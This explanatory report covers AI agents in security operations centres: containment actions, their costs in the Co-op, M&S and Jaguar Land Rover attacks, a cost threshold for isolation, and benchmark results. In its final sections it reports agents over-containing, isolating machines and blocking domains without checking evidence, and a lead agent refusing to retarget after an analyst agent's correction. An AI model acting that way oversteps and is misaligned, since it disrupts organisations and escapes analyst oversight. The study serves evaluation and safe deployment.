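# Human-Agent Collaboration in Cyber Incident Response: Containment, Shared Progress and Transfer of Control

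## Incident response, containment and the work now given to AI agents

Incident response is the organised work of finding, limiting, removing and recovering from a cyberattack. Much of it is done by a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's systems and handles warnings from security software. Analysts in the SOC investigate these warnings and decide how to respond. They have used language models as assistants since at least 2023, and some teams now also use agents, which are AI systems, usually built on a language model, that pursue a task by calling software tools over many steps. An agent can search a log or look up a suspicious address. With the right permissions, it can also disconnect a machine from the network or lock an account, which can stop an intruder but can also halt business operations.

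### An intrusion, and the people who see it

An attack on a manufacturing firm might begin when an employee types a password into a fake login page. The intruder uses the password to sign in through the firm's remote-access service, gets onto the employee's office computer, and runs commands to learn what else that computer can reach. The intruder then finds an administrator's password on the computer and uses it to log in to a file server. Security staff call this move from one machine to another "lateral movement". The intruder copies customer records from the server to a computer outside the firm, then runs ransomware, which encrypts the firm's files and leaves the firm to either pay a ransom or restore the files from backups.

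Each of these steps leaves records. Endpoint software, the security software on each computer, logs the commands run there, and the remote-access service logs where each user connects from. A security information and event management (SIEM) system gathers these logs from the whole network and raises an alert when a record matches a detection rule. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports a survey of 444 security staff for the training organisation SANS. Asked what triggers a response from their security operations centre (SOC), 86% named endpoint alerts, 78% automated SIEM alerts, 77% reports from users and 63% evidence from analysts who had looked for intruders unprompted.

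An alert is only a reason to check whether an incident has occurred. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes events from incidents. An event is any observable occurrence on a computing asset, such as a login attempt. An incident actually or imminently jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or of a system, or breaks a law or security policy.

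Analysts call the sorting of alerts triage, and most alerts are harmless. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes triage from the experience of two of the researchers, who spent about fourteen months as analysts in a university's SOC. For a typical alert, an analyst there checked the reputation of an outside address, searched the SIEM for the internal machine that had contacted it, matched that machine's temporary network address to a device, and looked up the device's owner. Each lookup needed a different system. Analysts spent much of a shift copying values between browser tabs, and only a small fraction of the time on the judgement that closed the ticket.

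SOCs commonly divide analysts into tiers. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) lists the duties of each tier at eSentire, a company that monitors other organisations' networks around the clock. First-tier analysts triage alerts and pass on the complex ones. The second tier coordinates intermediate incidents and does deeper log analysis and forensics. The third tier's duties include overseeing major incidents and their containment. In the manufacturing firm, a first-tier analyst would see the unusual sign-in, and someone more senior would probably decide whether to disconnect the file server.

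Teams write playbooks, which are lists of steps to take, for common situations. They can also script parts of a playbook, so that software quarantines known malware without waiting for a person. A script's branches are fixed, so it is predictable but can handle only the cases its writer foresaw.

### The stages of response

Nelson and colleagues' document, published in April 2025, is Revision 3 of NIST Special Publication 800-61, the institute's guidance on incident response. The previous edition, from 2012, presented response as a cycle of four phases. Nelson and colleagues write that incidents were relatively rare then and that a team usually finished with one in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so Revision 3 spreads the work across the six functions of NIST's broader Cybersecurity Framework and has teams feed lessons back as they learn them.

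| Phase in the 2012 edition | Function in Revision 3 | In the manufacturing firm |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Govern, Identify, Protect | The firm settles who may disconnect a server, lists its machines and keeps backups |
| Detection and analysis | Detect | An analyst connects the odd sign-in with the commands on the office computer, and the team declares an incident |
| Containment, eradication and recovery | Respond, Recover | The team isolates machines and locks accounts, deletes the intruder's tools, and restores files from clean backups |
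| Post-incident activity | Identify (its Improvement category, which also draws on the two rows above) | The firm changes its remote-access rules |

Nelson and colleagues define containment as preventing an incident from expanding. A containment action does this by restricting a machine, an account or a connection. The best-known example is host isolation, which cuts a machine off from the network and usually leaves only the security team's own channel to it. Containment overlaps with the next stage, eradication. Nelson and colleagues list disabling breached accounts under eradication, but a team that locks a breached administrator account in the first minutes does so to keep the intruder from spreading.

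### Why containment sets speed against caution

A containment action loses value with delay. If the firm isolates the office computer before the intruder reaches the file server, it loses the use of one machine for a while. If it acts a little later, it may have to isolate the server as well, interrupting the work of everyone who depends on it.

The security company CrowdStrike (2026) measures the interval as breakout time, the time from an intruder's first access to the first lateral movement. The average across the criminal intrusions in its 2025 figures was 29 minutes, 65% faster than in 2024, which puts the earlier average near 48 minutes. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds, and in one intrusion data theft began within four minutes of first access. *Speed Wins When Identity Fails* (Feminella and Keyes, 2026) reports that in the 2025 caseload of ReliaQuest, another security company,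 the fastest breakout took four minutes and the fastest data theft took six.

Both companies sell faster response and counted their own cases. Their records, 27 seconds and four minutes, show how much the fastest time depends on which cases are counted. The average is a better guide for planning. If an alert waits half an hour in a queue, an intruder moving at the average pace will have moved beyond the first machine by the time an analyst opens it, and one who takes 27 seconds leaves no time for human review.

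The reasons for caution are equally practical, since the team has the least information when acting would help most. The odd sign-in may belong to an intruder or to a sales manager abroad. Containing something that was not compromised is called a false containment, and it interrupts work just as a correct containment does. This interruption, the action's disruption cost, can be large for a file server or a production line. Some organisations therefore let only their leadership approve the most disruptive steps, such as shutting down a critical service, and in many firms reaching an executive at night takes longer than 29 minutes.

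Haste can also leave the intruder in place. A team that isolates the one machine it knows about and then stops looking may miss others. Nelson and colleagues warn that a superficial search leads a team to underestimate an incident and lets the incident continue elsewhere. Some teams delay containment on purpose, diverting the intruder into a monitored sandbox to collect evidence. Nelson and colleagues advise talking to the legal department first, because the intruder may use the delay to compromise other systems.

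Their guidance suggests that organisations consider configuring security products to quarantine malware or move a compromised computer to an isolated network automatically. It also recommends that human responders keep the ability to choose and carry out containment actions by hand. Such automation carries out a decision that somebody made beforehand, whereas an agent would choose during the incident, using evidence it had gathered itself. The guidance was not designed around that situation. Nelson (2026) notes in slides from May 2026, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, that Revision 3 "does not presume adoption of AI on defender side".

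The closest precedent in Revision 3 for an AI agent is probably the outside service provider. Nelson and colleagues want the contract to define the provider's authority to act for the organisation, including whether it may make operational decisions such as immediately deactivating a service. A team that brings in an agent has no such contract, so it needs to set out the agent's authority in another document.

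### How an agent investigates

A chatbot returns one answer to one prompt. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents by their loop of planning, acting and reviewing the result, with a memory that carries earlier findings forward.

An analyst enters a ticket number into the agent that Banstola and colleagues built for the university SOC, and the language model reads the alert. The model outputs a request for a tool, for example a reputation check on the outside address. Ordinary software runs the check and returns the result as text, which the model reads with everything gathered so far before it requests the next tool. It might next request a SIEM search for the internal machine, then a lookup of the device and then of its owner. The order is not scripted, because each query depends on what the last one returned. The loop ends when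 the model has enough information to write a report with an assessment, the supporting evidence and a recommended action.

The model has no direct access to any of these systems. It can only request functions from a fixed list written by the builders, and the software checks the form of every request. Whoever writes the list therefore sets the agent's authority, meaning what it is permitted to do. In the university SOC, every function on the list only read data, so a failed run wasted an investigation but changed no systems. If the list also included a function that isolates a host, the same agent could take a machine off the network, even though its reasoning had not improved.

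### Which work agents do now

SOCs use language models to answer questions, investigate with read-only tools, and change systems. The independent evidence is much better for the first two uses.

Singh and colleagues provide the fullest record of question-answering. They analysed 3,090 queries that 45 eSentire analysts sent to GPT-4 over ten months, from May 2023 to March 2024. The model had no access to the internet or the company's internal systems, so it worked only from what analysts pasted in. Requests to explain, analyse or write computer commands made up 31% of queries, writing and editing text 22%, and code and scripts 11%. Analysts asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in only about 4% of queries.

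Singh and colleagues interpret that last figure as a preference among analysts for evidence over recommendations, so that the decision stays with them. Another possible explanation is that the model had little basis for a verdict, because it saw only a pasted fragment and policy kept confidential data out, and analysts may have known this. Use was also very uneven, with one analyst sending about 600 queries and 34 of the 45 falling into the low-use group. All were volunteers at a single company, and the study did not measure whether the answers made anyone faster or more accurate. Still, the pattern has persisted with newer models. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), an interview study with 25 SOC practitioners, most valued language models for reporting and for summarising threat intelligence, and a majority rejected them for detection and incident analysis.

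Read-only investigation goes a step further. At the university SOC, Banstola and colleagues compared the agent's draft with the analyst's final report on 108 tickets that six analysts worked between late April and the end of July 2026. The analysts kept some or all of the draft text on 91% of tickets, agreed with the agent's verdict on 67%, and kept its recommended action on 69%. On the other 34 tickets, they deleted the recommended action and filed the report without one. They never added a stronger action.

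Local knowledge explains part of the gap. The agent labelled 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 came from a single detection rule, which fired on a tunnelling service that students on that campus commonly set up for themselves. The analysts knew this, but the agent could not have learned it from any tool. Agreement between the agent and the analysts does not establish accuracy, however, because the analysts chose which tickets to bring and had read the agent's draft before they decided.

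Most figures on agents that change systems come from vendors. *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a survey by Darktrace, which sells AI security products, reports that generative AI has a role in 77% of security stacks. Of the respondents, 14% let AI take some remediation actions by itself, 70% let it act with human approval, 13% let it only recommend actions, and 2% give it no part in decisions. The share reporting independent action was higher among executives, at 18%, than among other staff.

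The 70% figure looks too high as a count of working agents. The survey's answer options do not separate agents from older machine-learning products, and Darktrace concedes that some respondents may misidentify the kinds of AI they have. Crowley found that 79% of respondents use AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% use them within a defined SOC workflow, while 43% use them outside one. The most common approach, at 38%, is to use a vendor's product without customising it. The Darktrace figure more likely reflects what teams would permit than how often an agent isolates a machine.

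Even so, the use of AI agents in SOCs grew by 118% in one year, according to The Hacker News (2026), which reports on the SOC-CMM 2026 survey. Without the starting level, this figure does not show how common agents are. About 10% of respondents said AI had delivered excellent value, 19% said good value, and 71% reported some value or none.

### What a team must decide before an agent may act

Moving an agent from reading to acting takes little more than a new function on its list. The decisions that should come first take longer, and each depends on those before it:

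1. The team works out what each containment action stops and what it costs, since a locked account and an isolated file server call for different amounts of proof.
2. It tests the agent's judgement while the agent still cannot change anything.
3. It decides which actions the agent may take alone.
4. It sets up a shared progress record, one account of the incident that analysts and agents both read and update.
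5. It settles when a decision passes from the agent to an analyst, or back again.
6. It builds the means to approve, stop and undo the agent's actions.
7. It names the person or organisation that answers for the result.

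## What each containment action stops and what it costs

A team can cut off an intruder at the machine, account or network, or it can switch off whole systems. Each option leaves the intruder some other way to continue and disrupts the system's users. In the manufacturing firm, locking the stolen administrator account would prevent the next login to the file server, but the intruder's tools would keep running on the office computer.

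### The main actions

| Action | What it stops | What it breaks | Effect on evidence | How the team reverses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host isolation | Remote control of the machine, and data theft and lateral movement from it | The user's network access, or everyone's work if the machine is a server | Keeps disk and memory while the machine stays on, though malware already running can still delete or encrypt local files | Releases the machine from the security console, usually within minutes of clearing it |
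| Disabling an account | New logins with that account on any machine | The owner's work, and any automated job that runs under the account | Keeps the account's logs and settings, which deleting the account might not | Re-enables the account with a new password |
| Ending sessions | Use of logins that are already open | Unsaved work | Keeps login records, but the team can no longer watch the intruder's session | Cannot restore the old session; the user signs in again |
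| Blocking a domain or address | Contact with one known outside server | Any legitimate service at the same address | Adds evidence, because logs of blocked attempts point to other infected machines | Deletes the rule |
| Closing a network segment | Traffic to and from a group of machines, including infected ones the team has not found | Every service that crosses the boundary | Keeps disks and memory, but logs may stop reaching the SIEM | Reopens connections in steps, after checking or rebuilding the machines inside |
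| Shutting systems down | Everything the intruder is running there, including encryption in progress | Everything the systems do | Keeps disks but loses memory, which may hold malware, open connections and encryption keys | Restarts systems in order of dependency, after checking each |

Some of these actions do little alone. After an administrator disables an account, an open session may keep working until its token (the digital pass issued at login) expires, often about an hour later for cloud services. Ending the sessions removes that access, but if the account still works, an intruder who knows the password can sign back in. Teams therefore tend to disable the account, end its sessions and reset the password. Host isolation has a similar limit, since the intruder can use a password stolen from the isolated machine elsewhere.

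Shutting down a machine damages evidence more than any other containment action. Some malware exists only in memory, which is lost when the power goes off, whereas an investigator can still copy the memory of an isolated machine. But isolation will not stop ransomware that is already encrypting the disk, so shutting the machine down may then be the better choice, even though the memory is lost.

Co-op, a British retailer, took many of the actions in this table within about a week. Its chief digital information officer, Rob Elsey, described the sequence to MPs in the Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). On Friday 25 April 2025, an attacker impersonated an employee, answered the security questions and got the employee's account reset. About an hour later the attacker began to misuse the account, and security software restricted it within minutes. Staff spent the next 12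 to 24 hours locking accounts. On Sunday they restricted remote access, which stopped some employees from reaching certain systems from home.

The following Thursday, software inside the network began trying to contact a website that the attackers controlled. Security tools blocked known hostile addresses. But the team was watching about 4,000 website contacts a minute and could not be sure its list of hostile addresses was complete, so it stopped all communication in that zone of the network. It then found that the intrusion had spread to several of the main controllers. The block stayed in place for about a week while staff rebuilt roughly 40 key systems, and service returned after about 14 days.

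The early steps worked only against accounts or addresses the team already knew about. Closing the zone also stopped activity the team had not yet found, but it disrupted far more of the business. Depots went back to manual processes. Co-op's legal services business was hit harder than most of the group because its staff signed in through the methods the team had locked, and it stopped taking new clients. Payments and online shopping ran on separate network segments and kept working.

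### Technical and business reversibility

An action is technically reversible if the team can return the system to its earlier state. It is reversible for the business only if the organisation can also recover the work and money it lost in the meantime. Isolating an office laptop is usually reversible in both senses, because the user can catch up the next day. Isolating a payment server is technically just as easy to reverse, but a customer who could not pay may have bought elsewhere, and a supplier who went unpaid may have stopped a delivery.

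An action that cannot be undone may still do little harm. Nobody can restore a session once the team has ended it, but the user may lose only the minute it takes to sign in again. Other losses are more serious, but an organisation can make them good with extra work. Co-op's funeral business carried out every funeral while working on paper, and its staff then had to enter the paper records into the restored systems.

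A console's undo button therefore shows only that an action is technically reversible. A team that sorts actions by this alone would put those taken on the laptop and the payment server in the same group.

### Co-op and Marks and Spencer

Attackers also used impersonation to enter the systems of the retailer Marks and Spencer (M&S) on 17 April 2025, and the company noticed on 19 April. Early coverage contrasted the two firms. In the BBC's *'They yanked their own plug'*, people who claimed responsibility for both attacks complained that Co-op had taken its services offline before they could deploy ransomware. This account came only from the criminals, and both companies declined to comment. Jen Ellis of the Ransomware Task Force, an expert group, thought Co-op had made a good decision by accepting a short disruption to avoid a longer one. Two months later, Co-op told MPs that it had prevented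 the ransomware's deployment.

M&S chairman Archie Norman told the Business and Trade Sub-Committee that M&S had also shut systems down as a defence, though he believed Co-op had probably done so more radically. This weakens the contrast between the two companies. Restoring the systems safely was harder. During the early recovery M&S allowed no remote working, so everyone repairing the systems had to be inside a protected data centre, which slowed the work.

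Co-op (2026) estimates that its own protective restrictions cost £285 million in revenue and £107 million in profit. The lost profit includes £86 million in margin and £21 million in one-off costs. It covers only the direct impact, and Co-op reports that some shoppers changed their habits afterwards, so the full cost was probably higher.

M&S suspended online clothing orders for seven weeks and click-and-collect for nearly four, according to Retail Gazette's *Marks & Spencer expects return to profit growth after cyber attack* (2026). Norman estimated that M&S lost roughly £10 million of profit for each week without online trading. M&S's *Full Year Results for the 52 Weeks Ended 28 March 2026* (2026) show adjusted profit before tax falling from £881.1 million to £671.4 million. The £671.4 million includes £100 million of insurance money and excludes £131.3 million of incident costs, so the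 fall understates the damage. In fashion, home and beauty, adjusted operating profit fell from £478.0 million to £213.4 million. M&S attributes this to marking down and clearing excess seasonal stock, mostly in the second half of the year, months after online orders had resumed.

Co-op lost less than M&S and took systems offline sooner, but the figures don't prove that the earlier shutdown caused the smaller loss, because the companies differed in other ways. M&S sells a third of its clothing and homeware online, whereas the attack did not affect Co-op's online business. Co-op had divided its network into separate zones, while M&S had a mixture of old and new systems that was harder to divide. Co-op also detected the intruder within about an hour, whereas M&S took two days. Spending data can't isolate the effect of the earlier shutdown either. Infosecurity Magazine's *M&S and Co-op Hacks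 Classified as Single Cyber Event* reports that average daily spending fell by 22% at M&S and 11% at Co-op, but the first figure covers the period without online shopping and the second covers the first 30 days.

No one knows what the ransomware would have cost Co-op. The disconnection came too late to protect its members' data. The attackers had already copied the personal details of all 6.5 million members, according to the timeline in Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors*. The case is most useful for showing that containment can cost more than £100 million even when it achieves its main purpose and payments and online sales keep running.

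### Jaguar Land Rover

The carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) began with the action in the last row of the table. After an attack that began on 31 August 2025, it first shut down all its systems worldwide, as JLR (2025) reported. Production stopped, and on 23 September JLR extended the pause to 1 October in its *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025). Factories began a phased restart on 8 October and returned to normal by mid-November.

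JLR recorded £196 million in cyber-related costs for the quarter to September, which the technology news site DIGIT notes excludes lost sales. It lost £485 million before tax and exceptional items that quarter, compared with a profit of £398 million a year earlier. The factories were back at full rate for half of the following quarter, but JLR (2026) reported that revenue still fell by 39% and that it lost £310 million, partly because cars took time to reach dealers around the world. Autocar Professional's *JLR Cuts Down FY26 Outlook as Cyber-Attack Disruptions Drag Performance* reports that PB Balaji, who became chief executive that autumn, told reporters JLR could not make up the lost weeks of production within the financial year.

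For the full year, profit before tax and exceptional items was £14 million, down from £2.5 billion. The shutdown accounts for only part of that fall. JLR (2026) also blames US tariffs, a difficult Chinese market and the planned end of older Jaguar models.

Other firms lost money too. Computer Weekly reports that the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit, estimated the cost to the UK economy at £1.9 billion, within a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, and counted more than 5,000 affected organisations. The estimate depended on when production would recover, which the centre thought might not be until January 2026. JLR's production recovered sooner, so the true cost may be lower.

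JLR did not disclose in its announcements how far the intruders had got when it switched everything off, so outsiders cannot tell whether the shutdown prevented something worse or a narrower one would have been enough.

### A threshold for acting at once

Executives at these companies took hours or days to make their largest decisions. An agent that handles alerts faces smaller versions of these decisions many times a day, and a simple calculation can guide them.

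Let *p* be the probability that a machine is compromised. Let *L* be the avoidable loss, meaning the harm that acting now would prevent if the machine is compromised. Let *D* be the disruption cost of the action. Acting costs *D* whether the suspicion is right or wrong. Not acting costs *L* if the machine is compromised and nothing if it is clean, so its average cost is *p* × *L*. Acting at once is cheaper on average when

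*pL* > *D*, or equivalently *p* > *D*/*L*.

The ratio *D*/*L* is the threshold. Here it is for two invented assets at the manufacturing firm, a finance department laptop called FIN-23 and a payment server called PAY-2:

| | FIN-23 | PAY-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption cost *D* | £400 | £300,000 |
| Avoidable loss *L* | £200,000 | £1.5 million |
| Threshold *D*/*L* | 0.2% | 20% |
| Average loss avoided if *p* is 10% | £20,000 | £150,000 |
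| Isolate at once if *p* is 10%? | Yes | No |

At a threshold of 0.2%, or one in 500, the firm could isolate 499 clean laptops for every compromised one and still break even, because 500 isolations at £400 each cost £200,000, the same as the loss they prevent. A high rate of false containment on laptops is therefore not in itself evidence of bad judgement. On PAY-2, the firm loses money if more than four in five isolations are mistaken.

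*L* covers only the harm that containment can still prevent. By the time Co-op closed its network zone, the attackers had copied members' data, so closing it could prevent only the ransomware. Delay reduces *L*, which raises the threshold. If an intruder on PAY-2 has already done £900,000 of the £1.5 million in damage, isolation can prevent at most £600,000, and the threshold rises from 20% to 50%.

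The rule also sets the threshold for isolation slightly too high. If PAY-2 is compromised, the firm will probably have to take it offline for cleaning anyway, so isolating it early adds little disruption. Counting *D* only when the machine is not compromised changes the test to *pL* > (1 − *p*)*D*, which gives a threshold of *D*/(*L* + *D*). PAY-2's threshold drops from 20% to about 17%, and FIN-23's hardly changes.

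Some agent designs weigh similar quantities without using *p*. *AgentSOC* (Roy and Singh, 2026) describes a prototype that scores each action as 0.7 times its containment value minus 0.3 times its business impact. In a test involving a suspicious login from a finance workstation to a database server, isolating the workstation scored highest at 0.599, with a containment value of 0.92 and an impact of 0.15. Disabling the user's account came second at 0.498, and monitoring alone scored 0.105.

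The language model in the prototype had also proposed a harmless explanation, with a confidence of 0.21. An earlier step discarded it because it matched no known service or scheduled task, and the scoring then ignored the chance that the login was harmless. This hardly matters for a workstation, since almost any serious suspicion exceeds a threshold as low as FIN-23's. For a payment server, the same method could recommend isolation on evidence that does not justify it.

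### What the threshold leaves out

The estimates are rough, and errors matter more for some assets than others. If the firm has overestimated *L* for FIN-23 by a factor of ten, the threshold rises to 2%, which is still low. For PAY-2, halving *L* raises the threshold to 40%, and doubling it lowers the threshold to 10%. Many real suspicions fall between 10% and 40%, so the team should focus its estimating effort on the expensive assets.

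Part of the difficulty is deciding what to count. While M&S was offline, the BBC cited a Bank of America estimate that the attack was costing it £43 million a week, more than four times the weekly profit loss that Norman later gave. The bank may have been counting lost sales as well as profit. *D* is roughly an hourly cost multiplied by the hours until the system is back, and those hours are even harder to estimate. JLR was still extending its pause three weeks after shutting down. The probability *p* is also hard to estimate, because an agent's stated confidence is not a measured probability until someone has tested it.

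At a low threshold, small errors in *p* add up. Suppose an agent sees 200 laptop alerts a day, gives each a 0.5% chance of being real, and isolates every laptop at a cost of £400 each. If the estimate is right, the firm spends £80,000 a day and avoids an average of £200,000 in losses. If the true chance is 0.1%, it avoids only £40,000 on average and is £40,000 worse off each day.

A single error can also isolate many machines at once. A faulty detection rule might flag 300 laptops in the same minute, and an agent that judges each one separately would isolate them all. The total cost could exceed £120,000, because the estimate of £400 per laptop assumes that a technician is free to help. If technicians can clear 20 laptops an hour, the last user waits 15 hours, and if the laptops include the whole finance department's at the end of the month, the firm may miss its payroll. Because the harm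 from each isolation depends on how many others are in force, a team needs a limit on the total number of isolated machines as well as a threshold for isolating each one.

Dependencies cause a similar underestimate. Co-op's legal staff lost their work because they shared a login method with the affected systems, and independent co-operative societies that bought their stock through Co-op had supply problems although nobody had attacked them. A firm also has to decide whose losses to count in *D*. JLR's shutdown hurt its suppliers badly enough that JLR fast-tracked a £500 million financing scheme to pay them earlier. Co-op considered shops in the Highlands and islands, where customers have no other retailer nearby. An estimate based on sales alone would give these shops very little weight.

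The rule also assumes a choice between full isolation and nothing, but a team can often wait a few minutes for an analyst or take a smaller step. Suppose the firm can block all of PAY-2's outgoing traffic except its connection to the bank, and that this costs £20,000 and prevents £1 million of the £1.5 million loss. The threshold for this partial block is only 2%. At a 10% probability, it saves £80,000 on average, while full isolation loses £150,000. Full isolation costs £280,000 more than the partial block and prevents the remaining £500,000 of loss, so the partial block raises the threshold for full isolation from 20% to 56%.

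*Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (Cai, DeStefano and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for a test of AI agents. Its sample response isolates two non-critical engineering workstations but leaves a server running, blocking only its traffic to a suspicious range of addresses. The design also treats taking no action as the correct answer when the evidence does not support containment.

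Finally, averages don't account for whether a company could survive a loss. Norman told MPs that M&S might not have coped if the attack had come years earlier, when it carried £2 billion of debt. A company in that position could reasonably act below the threshold to avoid a loss it would not survive, or hold back above it if the shutdown itself might bankrupt the company.

### Gathering the figures before an incident

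The average breakout takes 29 minutes, which is too short to work out these numbers. The team needs to record them beforehand in a form the agent can look up by machine name.

To estimate *D*, the team sorts assets into classes, such as office laptops or warehouse servers, and prices only the critical ones individually. It asks each system's owner what stops if the system is offline for an hour, a day and a week, because costs rarely grow in proportion to the length of the outage. For FIN-23, £400 might represent five hours of an employee's time and three of a technician's, at £50 an hour. For PAY-2, £300,000 might represent six hours at £50,000 an hour. The team can check the owners' answers against records of past outages and use planned maintenance to find dependencies that the owners forgot. The estimate also depends on the date, since a payroll server costs more to isolate on payday.

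A manual fallback lowers *D* only if it works. Dominic Kendal-Ward, Co-op's general counsel, told the Business and Trade Sub-Committee that Co-op had paper systems and that the important point was how often a company tests them. Nick Folland, his counterpart at M&S, advised other firms to make sure they could run on pen and paper.

*L* depends on what an intruder could reach from the machine. The team lists the data stored there, the passwords likely to be in its memory and the systems it can connect to. It then estimates the cost of a serious incident and the chance that isolating this machine would prevent one. If a ransomware attack would cost the firm £4 million and an intruder left alone on FIN-23 has a 5% chance of launching one, *L* is £200,000. *L* would be much higher for an administrator's laptop, even though isolating it costs about the same.

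Roy and Singh's prototype stores this information, including asset records, user privileges, network connections and business impact. They acknowledge that their impact scores are simplified rules of thumb rather than live business data, and that the test network had only 50 machines. Keeping such a store current in a large company is probably harder than building it, since one new connection between two systems can change how much disruption isolating either would cause.

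For some assets *D* is larger than *L*, so the threshold exceeds 100% and no amount of evidence would justify isolation. For others, such as equipment that protects people, a price makes little sense. The team puts both kinds on a list of assets that must not be isolated, with an alternative for each:

| Asset | Why the agent must not isolate it | What the team can do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Domain controller, the server that checks logins across the network | Staff could not sign in, and nor could the responders | Restrict which machines can administer it and reset administrator passwords |
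| Server that manages the security software | Responders could lose the channel they use to isolate and release other machines | Limit logins to named responders |
| Safety controller on a production line | Isolation could endanger workers | Close the link between the factory and office networks, once engineers confirm the line can run without it |
| Payroll server on payday | Employees would go unpaid | Block all outgoing traffic except to the bank |

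The alternatives matter because intruders target several of these machines. At Co-op, the intrusion had reached the main controllers, and the team had to keep a whole zone closed while it rebuilt them. A list with no alternatives would leave the agent unable to respond on the machines where an intruder can do the most harm. The list should also be short, with a named owner and a review date for each entry, since every department has a reason to want its own server on it.

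## Testing the agent's judgement before it can act

The threshold for isolating a machine is useful only if the team knows how often the agent is right when it calls a machine compromised. To be right, the agent needs the skill to detect real attacks and the restraint to leave a machine alone when the evidence does not implicate it. An agent that called every machine compromised would never miss an attack, but isolating all those machines would shut down the firm.

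In *SIR-Bench*, Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) at Amazon Web Services measured both missed attacks and false alarms. They took patterns from 129 past investigations and replayed variations of them in test cloud environments, producing 794 cases, of which 475 were attacks and 319 were harmless activity that looked suspicious. Their agent recognised 97.1% of the attacks but also flagged 85 (27%) of the harmless cases as attacks. From operational records, they estimate that second-tier analysts recognise 85% to 90% of attacks and wrongly flag 20% to 30% of harmless cases. The agent recognised a larger share of attacks than the analysts and had a similar false alarm rate, though the analysts had not worked the same cases.

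The benchmark's combined score gives detection nine times the weight of false alarms, partly because a false alarm wastes an analyst's time but causes no direct security harm. That weighting is reasonable while an analyst reads the verdict, but if the verdict triggers the isolation of a machine, each false alarm disrupts the organisation.

False alarms also matter more in a real SOC, where far fewer than 60% of alerts are attacks. If one alert in 100 were an attack, an agent with these error rates would flag about 10 real attacks and 264 harmless alerts in every 1,000 alerts, so a flagged machine would have a 3.6% chance of being compromised. That exceeds the 0.2% threshold for isolating the laptop FIN-23, but not the 20% threshold for isolating the payment server PAY-2.

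An agent's action can also contradict its conclusion within one incident. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes a simulated incident in which an analyst agent worked out that the second of two remote-access gateways was compromised. The lead agent had already contained the first gateway and refused to change the target. In its final record, the analyst agent named the right gateway in the narrative but entered the wrong one in the field for the contained host. Grading only the narrative would have missed the error.

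### OpenSec

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) gives language models working containment tools in a simulated network and scores how they use them. Every run includes an attack with five stages: a phishing email, the use of a stolen password, lateral movement, access to data, and an attempt to send the data out. Another language model plays the attacker, but software restricts it to moves that fit the current stage.

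The defending agent has 15 steps. At each step it can search logs, open an email or an alert, isolate a machine, block a domain, reset a user's account, or submit its final report. The attack advances while the agent investigates. A program compares the agent's actions with the facts of the scenario. An agent that writes "isolate this host" in its report but never calls the isolation tool gets no credit for containment.

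For the paper, which appeared in January 2026, Barnes ran four models through 40 episodes each. The follow-up, *frontier security agents lack restraint* (2026), had results for eight models by February. The fourth column of the table is calculated from the second and third. A "checked" action is one the agent took after fetching trusted evidence about the target.

| Model | Episodes with any containment, of 40 | Episodes with a wrong containment | Share wrong when the agent acted | Actions checked first | Average step of first containment |
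|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40 | 33 | 83% | 37.5% | 4.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25 | 18 | 72% | 39.2% | 10.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30 | 23 | 77% | 42.9% | 8.6 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 37 | 26 | 70% | 54.2% | 9.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex (added later) | 39 | 24 | 62% | 35.2% | 4.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 (added later) | 21 | 18 | 86% | 26.7% | 10.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (added later) | 40 | 37 | 93% | 72.2% | 9.8 |
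| Claude Opus 4.6 (added later) | 40 | 39 | 98% | 62.6% | 7.8 |

Every model identified the real threat when it acted, but most also contained something else. GPT-5.2 took containment action in every episode and made at least one wrong containment in 82.5% of them. Sonnet 4.5 investigated for much longer before acting and made a wrong containment in 45% of episodes. Depending on which of the paper's four models was acting, only 37.5% to 54.2% of containment actions followed a check of trusted evidence about the target.

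Sonnet 4.5's lower rate is due in large part to inaction. It contained nothing in 15 of its 40 episodes, and the attacker reached the data-theft stage in all 15. It got something wrong in 18 of the 25 episodes where it did act, or 72%, which is much closer to GPT-5.2's rate. A team that looked only at the 45% figure might choose Sonnet 4.5 for its restraint and get an agent that sometimes does nothing to contain an attack.

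Checking evidence did not always prevent wrong containments either. Sonnet 4.6 checked before 72.2% of its actions, more than any other model, and still made a wrong containment in 37 episodes. An action counts as checked if the agent had looked up trusted evidence about the machine, even if that evidence did not point to a compromise.

Barnes found that GPT-5.2 tended to err by isolating the machine that the attacker would move to next, and by blocking harmless domains with names related to billing or human resources. Barnes attributes these errors to the model acting on what it had learned in training about which targets usually matter, rather than on evidence from the episode. Some of these actions might be sensible precautions on a low-value asset. OpenSec deducts the same amount for any wrong isolation, whether the machine is a spare laptop or a payment server, so its error rates include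 some actions that a cost threshold would allow.

### How far the OpenSec results go

The 82.5% figure counts episodes, not actions. Most of GPT-5.2's containment actions were right, with about 43 wrong ones for every 100 correct. Every episode contains an attack, so the test does not show how often an agent would isolate a machine after a harmless alert, the usual kind in a SOC.

Barnes did not test human analysts on the same episodes. Analysts might also contain too much with 15 steps and an attack in progress, so the results cannot show that an agent is worse than the analyst it would assist.

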